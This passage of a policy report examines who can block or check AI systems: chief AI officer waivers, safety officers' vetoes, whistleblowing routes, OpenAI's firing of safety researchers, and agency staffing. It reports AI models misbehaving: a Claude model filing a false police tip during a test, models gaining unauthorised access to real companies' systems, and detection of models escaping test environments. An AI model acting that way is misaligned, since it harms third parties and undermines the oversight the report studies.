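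Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release an entire model, Astra 6.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The update was better than Astra at persisting with tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. Someone at OpenAI evidently had the authority to stop the release of a finished model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to journalists, but this does not show that she made it.

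### Waivers in government and at NASA

A US federal chief AI officer has a different kind of authority, because the officer's clearest formal power is to excuse a system from the rules. Under the 2025 memo from the Executive Office of the President, the officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular high-impact system. The officer must first determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would do one of two things:

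- increase the overall risks to safety or rights
- create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

The officer must consult other relevant officials but cannot delegate the decision to someone more junior. The officer must report a waiver's scope, justification and evidence to the budget office within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid and reassess it if the system or its use changes significantly, and can revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as law and government policy allow, or announce that it has no waivers.

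An officer who controls waivers can also stop a system, because an agency needs a waiver to keep using a high-impact system that skips a required practice. If managers of the benefits agency's fraud model wanted to skip testing because claims were piling up, they would have to convince the officer that testing would seriously obstruct the agency's work. If the officer refused, the managers would have to test the model or switch it off.

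The managers do not need a waiver if another official rules that the model is not high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of that ruling too, but it sends the ruling to the budget office only on request, and the official does not have to recertify it each year. Someone who wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to argue that the rules do not apply instead of asking for an exception.

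NASA's experience shows why it matters who controls exceptions. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. Foam was not supposed to come off the tank, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as an acceptable risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme had granted more than 3,000 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the vehicle. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

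In its 2003 report, the board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

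The White House memo includes only part of this design. It puts one senior person in charge of waivers, and its yearly certification would catch forgotten exceptions like those the board found at NASA. But the chief AI officer must also promote AI, whereas the board wanted whoever grants exceptions to have no stake in the programme's progress. The board also wanted the same authority to decide what counted as a warning sign. Under the memo, someone in the office that wants to use a system can make the comparable decision about whether it is high-impact.

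NASA eventually divided the authority among its engineering, safety and medical organisations. Disputes between them and a programme manager can go up to NASA's administrator. Even at NASA, the technical experts can block a project only until the agency's leadership overrules them.

### When an executive overrules the officer

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A delay would cost the developer $100 million and let its engineers remove the danger completely.

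The safety officer considers the harm to everyone. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. That is twice the cost of the delay, so she blocks the release.

The chief executive considers the harm to the company, which would bear 30% of the damage, or $3 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers. Other people would bear the rest. The company's expected cost is 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the chief executive overrules her. Neither has disputed the 2% or made an arithmetic mistake.

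With these costs, the officer would want a delay whenever the chance of harm was above 1%, but the chief executive would want one only above about 3.3%. When the chance is between those figures, an officer who can be overruled doesn't affect the decision unless overruling her has a downside for the chief executive. The next table shows what happens when it does.

| Consequence of overruling the officer | Expected cost to the company of releasing now | Cost of delay | Chief executive's choice |
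|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $100 million | Release |
| A fine of $1 million | $61 million | $100 million | Release |
| Publicity that costs the company $50 million in lost business and staff | $110 million | $100 million | Delay |
| A record of the warning that raises the company's share of any damage to 60% | $120 million | $100 million | Delay |

A $1 million fine, equal to the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, does not change the decision here. Overruling the officer would have to cost the company more than $40 million to do that. If the company pays only when the harm occurs, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, because there is only a 2% chance of having to pay it. Immediate publicity can therefore influence an executive even if it costs the company much less than a penalty after a disaster would have to, especially if the company might not have $2 billion left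 by then.

A company can discourage its chief executive from overruling the safety officer without publishing everything. It could require the chief executive to sign a written explanation and send it to the independent directors before the release, or show it to a regulator in confidence. This would suit cases where a public account of the danger would help attackers. But confidential explanations deter the executive less, so they work only if the people who receive them are willing to act.

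The example is too simple. It assumes the delay removes all the danger. If the engineers could remove only half of it, the delay would prevent $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $100 million, and the officer would have no clear reason to insist on it. The example also counts only the developer's cost of waiting. Customers also lose if a useful model arrives late, while some of the developer's lost sales go to competitors and are not a loss to society. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay may not prevent much harm.

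People also disagree about the probability of harm. If the chief executive believes it is 0.5%, the expected harm to everyone is $50 million, and releasing the model would be the right decision even for a company that bore all of it. The chief executive may be right. The company's own share would be only $15 million, but a penalty of more than $85 million for overruling a decision to delay would still make it wait, because the penalty would apply to honest and well-founded disagreements as well as selfish ones.

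The officer's incentives can be distorted too. If colleagues will blame her for a disaster but never for an unnecessary delay, she may block models that pose very little risk. Requiring her to publish her reasons as well, or to explain what evidence would change her mind, would make this less likely.

A penalty for overruling objections also gives managers a reason to prevent them. In the example, if the officer never formally objects, the chief executive can release the model without the company paying a penalty, which saves it $40 million in expected costs. Managers could ask her to raise her concerns in conversation instead of writing, schedule her review for after the decision, or leave the worrying test result out of her files.

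## How concerns reach the officer

A safety officer can use her authority, even an absolute veto, only on problems she knows about, and she can miss one even if nobody hides it. Suppose a worrying test result has to pass through three people before it reaches her, and each of them passes on such results 80% of the time. Someone might not pass one on because they think the test was faulty or a fix is nearly ready. The officer will then hear of only about half of the worrying results (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

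If staff use a confidential channel to report 30% of the results that don't reach the officer by the first route, she will hear about 66% in total. But this assumes that the two routes fail for different reasons. People who stay silent because they fear for their jobs will probably avoid the confidential channel too.

Concerns can reach an officer through her routine access to test results and plans, through reports from staff, and through reports of incidents once a model is in use.

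### Test results and plans

An officer who can open the test logs herself, instead of relying on a summary, also sees failed runs and abandoned tests. She needs access to plans too, while they are still easy to change.

A safety officer should have at least as much access as Anthropic now gives some outsiders. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). There is less reason to withhold the architecture from a safety officer, because she already works under the company's secrecy rules.

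METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An officer could use these too, since a tester may speak more frankly without her manager present. No officer can read every log, so officers rely on staff to tell them where to look.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, says that the policy is for employees and board members, but that outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use its reporting channel.

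Anthropic employees can raise a concern openly with colleagues or a manager, or report it anonymously through NAVEX, a third-party reporting platform. In 2024, they could reach the platform from a personal device, even after leaving Anthropic. They described the problem, attached any documents, and received a password that let them later exchange messages with whoever was handling the report.

By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 2.2 of the scaling policy, which was in force when Anthropic published the reporting policy, required the company to investigate reports, correct confirmed breaches and keep a record. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. The board might therefore not hear about individual minor cases, and the officer had some say over which cases counted as substantial.

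If the report is about the officer, the employee can send it to the board instead. In 2024 the director who received such reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. An independent director would be a better choice, because the officer and the chief executive make the main safety decisions together, so a complaint about one will often involve the other.

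Anonymity offers less protection when few people know about a problem. If only two people saw a test result, the officer can easily guess which one reported it, and the reporter then has to rely on the company's promise not to retaliate.

AIWI stresses that this covers only breaches of the scaling policy, so it is not a complete whistleblowing policy. The February 2026 rewrite made that limit more important. Knowingly misleading statements in a Risk Report would still be a breach, as would hiding too much of the report from outside reviewers. But missing a goal on the safety roadmap probably would not be, since the goals are not firm commitments. An employee who thought the company had given up on a goal would have to raise it some other way.

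### What California requires

SB 53 gives some employees a legal right to a similar channel. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously if the employees believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

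The company must update the person who reported a concern every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Every quarter it must also share summaries of the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. The monthly updates make it harder for a company to ignore a complaint, and the quarterly summaries mean that directors do not have to rely on the safety officer to tell them about reports.

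| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees and board members, and apparently some outside partners | Employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Breaches of the scaling policy | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the law |
| Who investigates | The Responsible Scaling Officer, unless the report concerns the officer | The company decides |
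| When directors hear | Regularly, about substantial cases and trends | At least every quarter |
| Protection from retaliation | A company promise | A legal ban, enforceable in court |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* mainly adds a legal ban on retaliation. It also forbids contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, so she is more likely to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

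The protection leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who has no safety duties but sees a colleague delete a bad result. It also covers only reports made to certain recipients: the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. A safety officer would normally qualify, but an outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list.

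### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the outside investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. METR had hired one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, to help read the logs. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

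The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. According to the article, people at OpenAI had disagreed over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

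The researchers had also campaigned to keep models' reasoning visible. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Some new designs would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot see. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt before he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

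On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story claiming that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings, each at 2 p.m., and fired them.

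OpenAI says the three employees it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not disclosed what information it believes they mishandled.

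All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to in Wang's conduct.

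The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding details, but outsiders cannot check a breach that it will not describe. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but they come from people defending their reputations. For staff who work with outside evaluators, the two accounts have different implications:

- **If OpenAI is right,** staff can talk to evaluators safely as long as they use approved channels and protect company secrets. They still need to know which channels and which secrets.
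- **If the researchers are right,** staff can lose their jobs over conversations that their work requires, particularly if they have also criticised the company's plans.

An employee who cannot tell which account is true still has a reason to say less to evaluators. She risks nothing personally by staying silent, whereas a misjudged message could end her career at the company. She may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The head of safety's part in Korbak's dismissal may also make staff warier of taking concerns to the person best placed to act on them.

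Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, asking the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture. Under that rule, OpenAI staff would have known what they could share, but the underlying dispute would have remained, because an evaluator may need to know about a model's architecture to judge whether its reasoning will stay visible.

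Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. OpenAI later announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Evaluators can still get access to the company, but the pilot does not show how freely staff speak to them.

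### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. It was in an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

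Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. It then stopped the test and told the police on 7 October. The police found that their website had marked the tip as spam, so it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The case did little harm, but it shows a weakness in incident reporting. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists several ways for outsiders to report problems to the company, including a form for security flaws, rewards for people who find them, and an email address for users. None of these helped, because the police did not know that they had received a tip from an AI model. Anthropic had the evidence in its records, but nobody had read the right transcript.

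Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The review also uncovered cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during those tests, the earliest of them in April.

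Anthropic has since added a faster route. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It might not have caught the police tip, because the model was supposed to use real websites and its mistake was what it did on them.

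SB 53 would not have sped up the discovery either. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But critical incidents are mostly cases in which someone has already been hurt or a catastrophic risk has come about, so the false tip would not have qualified. Even if it had, the deadline runs from discovery, so the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted toward it. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, within the 15-day limit.

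On 9 October the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This helps the victims of incidents a company has found, but an officer also needs someone to search for incidents the company has missed.

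### AI chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff in its large public health system two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they can use with patients' information. Doctors and nurses use them to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care, although neither tool was designed specifically for this. In January 2026, the department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, issued an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which reported that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of such tools.

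In June, the VA Office of Inspector General published its full review, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It found that the chief AI officer's team and the health system's AI institute had introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, which investigates medical errors. The centre's lead on AI described only one meeting about AI with the office that oversees the institute, and said that other attempts to make contact had not produced a joint working group.

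Staff report errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools had caused no problems, because the reporting form had no category for AI. If a chat tool left a drug allergy out of a summary and the patient had a reaction, staff might report only the reaction. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not made a formal decision.

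The department had also cut off information earlier, when it did not classify the chat tools as high-impact. As a result, the White House's minimum practices, including continuing monitoring, did not apply to them. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record. The department had classified another tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared for the chat tools, 79 were clinical, and most of those were for writing notes.

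One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors considered this consistent with the 2025 White House memo, which told agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that inhibit innovation. But a nurse who corrects a mistake in one note cannot see that the same mistake appears in other hospitals, so someone has to collect the reports centrally before a chief AI officer can notice a pattern.

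After the January warning, the department gave patient safety staff a seat on an AI assessment committee and began work to add an AI category to the reporting system. It aims to complete the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027. The new category will help only if the person filling in the form knows AI was involved, and the inspectors found that the department had no way to identify afterwards which records AI had helped to write.

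## Time, money and expertise

An officer who receives a warning needs time to read it, staff to look into it, and enough knowledge to judge how serious it is. Stanford University researchers studied the months after Young's 2024 memo and produced the most detailed evidence on whether US chief AI officers have these resources.

### The Stanford study

For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues examined 266 federal agencies and subagencies using information that was public on 20 October 2024. They looked for the name of each agency's chief AI officer on its website, on AI.gov and through search engines. They took the officers' career histories from sources such as official biographies and LinkedIn, and checked whether 240 agencies' budget requests included money for AI. They also interviewed a few chief AI officers,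 who remained anonymous.

The researchers then scored the 42 compliance plans that agencies had published. They inferred the budget office's template from wording that several agencies had copied into their plans. The template gave them 18 criteria, which they split into 58 questions, each answered yes, partly or no. The questions included whether the agency had an AI governance body and whether the plan identified the offices represented on it.

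| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Agencies that had publicly named a chief AI officer | 80 of 266 (30%) |
| Named officers who also held another main job | 71 of 80 (89%) |
| Named officers who came directly from outside government | 1 of 80 |
| Average request for the officer's operations, excluding the Defense Department | $270,000 |
| Defense Department's request for its Chief Digital and AI Officer | $435 million |
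| Plans that mentioned a governance body | 37 of 42 (88%) |
| Plans that reported internal guidance on generative AI | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Plans that reported safeguards for generative AI | 14 of 42 (33%) |
| Plans that detailed how the agency implemented those safeguards | 9 of 42 (21%) |

The 30% figure understates compliance. Agencies had to report whom they had chosen to the budget office but not to the public, and many of the 266 are parts of larger departments. The 24 largest agencies had all named someone. Agencies had also become better at publishing required documents. Of the large ones, 86% published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI, whereas only 12% of the agencies covered by a similar 2019 order had published the plans it required.

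The budget figures are harder to interpret. The Defense Department's office opened in 2022, before the White House required chief AI officers. It requested $386 million for its mission and only $49 million for staff. The Department of Transportation requested a little over $500,000 to cover four positions and other expenses. At that rate, the average request of $270,000 would pay for about two people. Only 20 agencies requested any staff to support the officer. The Commerce Department's plan described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Some agencies may have paid for the work from their general technology budgets, which the researchers could not see.

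Agencies were much more likely to report having a committee than to explain how they kept generative AI safe. This is unsurprising, since some gave the new task to an existing committee. The Social Security Administration, however, reported that it had blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, and the State Department required a human to review all generative AI output.

However, the memo did not require a plan to address every item in the template, so an agency whose plan left out its safeguards may still have had good ones. An agency's safeguards could also seem better than they were, because some of the 58 questions asked only about intentions. A plan can show that the State Department had a rule about human review, but not whether employees read the text before sending it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured formal compliance and could not assess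 whether it worked.

### One officer with two jobs

Of the 80 officers in the Stanford study, at least 23 were also chief information officers, who run an agency's computer systems. Twelve were chief data officers, five were chief technology officers, and some held three titles at once.

Officers gave the researchers several reasons for appointing existing officials. The deadline was short, and agencies often had no money for a new executive. An existing official already knew the agency's systems, its data and the people who would need to cooperate. One officer said that organisations may resist adding another senior executive, so an internal appointment causes less disruption. Another thought that a small agency might not have enough AI work to occupy someone full-time.

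Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post. One said that answering questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the media, on top of a large volume of AI work, could keep an officer who also holds another post from thinking more broadly about the job.

Both groups may be right about their own agencies. Suppose that overseeing each high-impact system takes three days a year, and that an officer who also holds another post can spare one day a week, or about 48 days a year. She could oversee 16 systems properly. An agency with three such systems would waste money on a full-time officer. In a department with 60, the work would take 180 days, so a part-time officer would have to skim most of the files or leave them to someone else.

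Taka Ariga held three posts at once at the Office of Personnel Management, including chief AI officer and chief data officer. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, he said that combining the posts made decisions faster and accountability clearer, but "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research group, added that someone in charge of both data and AI understands whether the data is good enough for the AI to work. But he said his group's survey of federal data officials showed a significant decline in collaboration with the public and the private sector, which he took as a sign that the officials were overstretched. The survey is weak evidence because only about 23 people answered it.

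The second job can also create a conflict of interest, depending on what the job is. A chief information officer may choose an AI system, run it and then, as chief AI officer, decide whether it can skip a safety requirement. Under the test the EU's Court of Justice applied to data protection officers, that official would probably be reviewing their own decisions. A chief data officer who does not buy or run the systems has less of a conflict. Holding both jobs is therefore reasonable at a small agency but hard to justify at a large department where the officer also runs the technology.

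### What the officers know

Young's memo required officers to have the necessary skills and expertise but set no minimum education or experience. In the Stanford study, 32 of the 80 officers had a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 34 had one in another field. Three held doctorates in computer science. More than half had worked in technology outside government, though few of them in jobs focused on AI. One officer told the researchers that the Chief AI Officer Council itself had too little knowledge of AI.

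In *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group that opposes housing discrimination, identified 16 chief AI officers and looked closely at eight whose agencies affect housing or lending. It compared the officers' experience, as described in their public profiles, with the 21 duties in Young's memo and with a model job description. The group based that description on 14 job advertisements from industry, a survey with 38 responses, and seven interviews.

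The eight officers generally had strong records in leadership, public service and modernising government technology, but had gaps in the subjects most relevant to oversight. Petrosyan and Akinwumi found little sign that most of them had applied experience of AI, of protecting civil rights or of checking whether AI systems complied with the law. The officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development had been its chief financial officer. By contrast, the Justice Department's Jonathan Mayer had a doctorate in computer science and a law degree, and was the only officer in the Stanford study to come directly from outside government.

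These findings are tentative because a short official biography may leave out relevant experience. The agencies did not provide their own job descriptions when the researchers asked. People affiliated with consumer rights groups, who might be expected to value civil rights experience, gave 61% of the survey responses. Wells Fargo, a bank that offers mortgages, sponsored the research.

The model job description also has a weakness as a standard for oversight. The industry advertisements included posts such as head of AI and vice president of AI, whose holders often build AI products. The advertisements asked for an average of nine years' direct experience in AI or a related field, which may be more than an overseer needs. An officer judging a fraud model at a benefits agency has to understand its error rates and how clerks use its scores, but does not need to know how to train it. She could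 also rely on a technical deputy, if the agency would pay for one.

One interviewee, a housing official named Jake Akervik, wanted agencies to give officers the power to say no when the risks outweigh the benefits. Expertise makes that power easier to use, because an officer who cannot follow a technical argument has to trust either the team that wants to launch the system or the person who objects to it.

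### Turnover since January 2025

Many of the officers in these studies have since left. Mayer left in early 2025. Lisa Einstein, the first chief AI officer of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, resigned in February 2025 after about six months (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month*, 2025). NASA's first chief AI officer, David Salvagnini, took the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation that autumn (FedScoop, *NASA has a new acting AI and data chief*). Gregory Barbaccia, who was both chief information officer and chief AI officer for the whole federal government, was due to leave on 31 August 2026 (FedManager, *Federal CIO Ranks See Major Shake-Up*).

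It also became harder to find out who held the posts. FedScoop's 2025 article *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified only 17 of the roughly two dozen officers on the council. The administration had taken down the public list on AI.gov. The Justice and Interior departments declined to name their officers, and four other agencies did not answer.

The most recent roster is GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026. It covers 25 agencies besides the White House. It lists the officer as unknown at six of them and names no chief AI officer at a seventh, the National Archives. Seven more have acting officers, and the remaining 11 have a named officer who is not described as acting.

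| Agency | Changes since January 2025 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Clark Minor succeeded Peter Bowman-Davis, and David Hong succeeded Minor | Acting officer |
| National Science Foundation | Dorothy Aronson left in May 2025 and her acting successor, Thu Williams, in January 2026 | Acting officer, reportedly |
| State | Amy Ritualo took over in January 2025 | Still acting |
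| Homeland Security | Antoine McCord held the post from March 2025 to August 2026 | Unknown |
| Housing and Urban Development | Eric Sidle left for another department | Unknown |
| Justice | Jonathan Mayer left in early 2025 | Unknown |

An agency whose AI officer is unknown may still have one, since it may have given the name only to the budget office. But Homeland Security and Housing and Urban Development show a risk of giving one person two posts. At both, the departing AI officer was also chief information officer. The roster names each successor as chief information officer but does not show whether they also took over the AI post. An agency will fill the information post quickly because it needs someone to run its computers, but the AI post can lapse without anybody noticing.

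Acting officers can do the work, and Ritualo has done it for almost two years. But an acting officer who hopes to get the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will decide. Each new officer also needs time to learn which systems the agency uses and which assurances to distrust. A few officers have provided continuity, including Christopher Alvares at the Department of Agriculture and Zach Whitman at the General Services Administration, who have both held the post since 2023.

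Many chief AI officers still have a second role. At least ten of the 18 officers named on the October roster hold another senior data or technology post, or a title that combines data with AI. GovCIO Media & Research's July article on combined posts identifies two more, at the Treasury and Veterans Affairs, bringing the total to at least 12, or two-thirds. The true share may be higher because the roster doesn't always list other jobs, so the figure does not show a fall from the 89% in the Stanford study.

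Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, argue that the officers' backgrounds have changed too, and that council members under Trump have more experience of cybersecurity and operations than those under Biden had. Their evidence is thin, because they compared 17 members with nine and listed Mayer as a current member more than a year after he had left. Their count of federal AI contracts, which is more useful here, rose from 961 in 2024 to 1,743 in 2026, so the officers probably have considerably more to oversee.

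### The staff below the officer

A department can spend heavily on AI and very little on checking it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division is part of an office for which the department had requested $435 million.

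The article describes an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy were still incomplete in April 2026. A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the division's staff were busy with other tasks, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have helped with. The Pentagon office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being reorganised.

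The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, lost even more of its AI oversight staff. Three-quarters of its AI governance team have left, Government Executive (2026) reported. A separate AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025, before the agency disbanded it. The GAO warned that the agency might have to stop using some of its AI as a result. Cutting oversight staff can therefore slow the adoption of AI, which the administration wants to speed up. If managers keep the systems running anyway, the cuts can also leave nobody with time to check them, as critics fear.

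### Turnover and resources at AI developers

OpenAI has had trouble keeping a head of preparedness. The first, Aleksander Madry, took charge in October 2023, and the company moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the role by April 2025 and later became head of recruiting. OpenAI then appears to have had no dedicated head for about ten months, until Scandinaro arrived in February 2026.

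The post was vacant in July 2025, when OpenAI first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability in biology under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group and other staff could still apply the framework, but no single person had the job of making sure tests were ready before the models that needed them. Neither of the first two heads stayed for a full year, which is little time to build a set of tests and see whether they predict anything.

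Pay is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. OpenAI advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus equity, about twice what the average agency in the Stanford study requested for its chief AI officer's entire operation. But few people have the necessary skills, and rival developers also want to hire them. Anthropic avoided a search by giving its equivalent post to senior technical executives, who had to do it alongside another demanding job.

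Published figures on developers' safety staff are scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. The figures are his own estimate, and they depend on whose work counts as safety.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's supply grew, because the promise covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023. If the total supply grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it.

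## Compliance drift

Compliance drift is the gradual shrinking of a role from changing what an organisation does to producing the documents that rules require. It can happen without anyone intending it, because an officer who is short of time tends to do the work that has a deadline and leave other work undone. The White House budget office can count the compliance plans it receives and see which are late, but it can't easily count the systems that an officer's questions made safer, because a team that drops a bad design rarely records why.

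Suppose an officer works 200 days a year and each required document takes five days. She can also seriously challenge a system by reading the raw test results and talking to the people who use it. Each challenge takes 25 days and changes the decision one time in three. If ten documents are due, she has 150 days left for six challenges, which change two decisions a year. If 30 are due, she has time for only two challenges, which change two decisions every three years, though a superior who counts documents will think her output has tripled.

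But writing a document can also change a decision. A manager who has to describe how people can appeal against a system may realise that no appeal is possible. In this example, the 20 extra documents make up for the four lost challenges if at least one in 15 of them changes a decision. Whether more paperwork is a sign of drift therefore depends on how often it changes decisions.

### Symbolic compliance

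In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect a well-run organisation to have them. These structures earn trust and support whether or not they improve the work. Where they would interfere with the work, organisations let everyday practice diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. A decoupled agency might have an AI governance board that meets on schedule while programme managers choose systems much as they did before.

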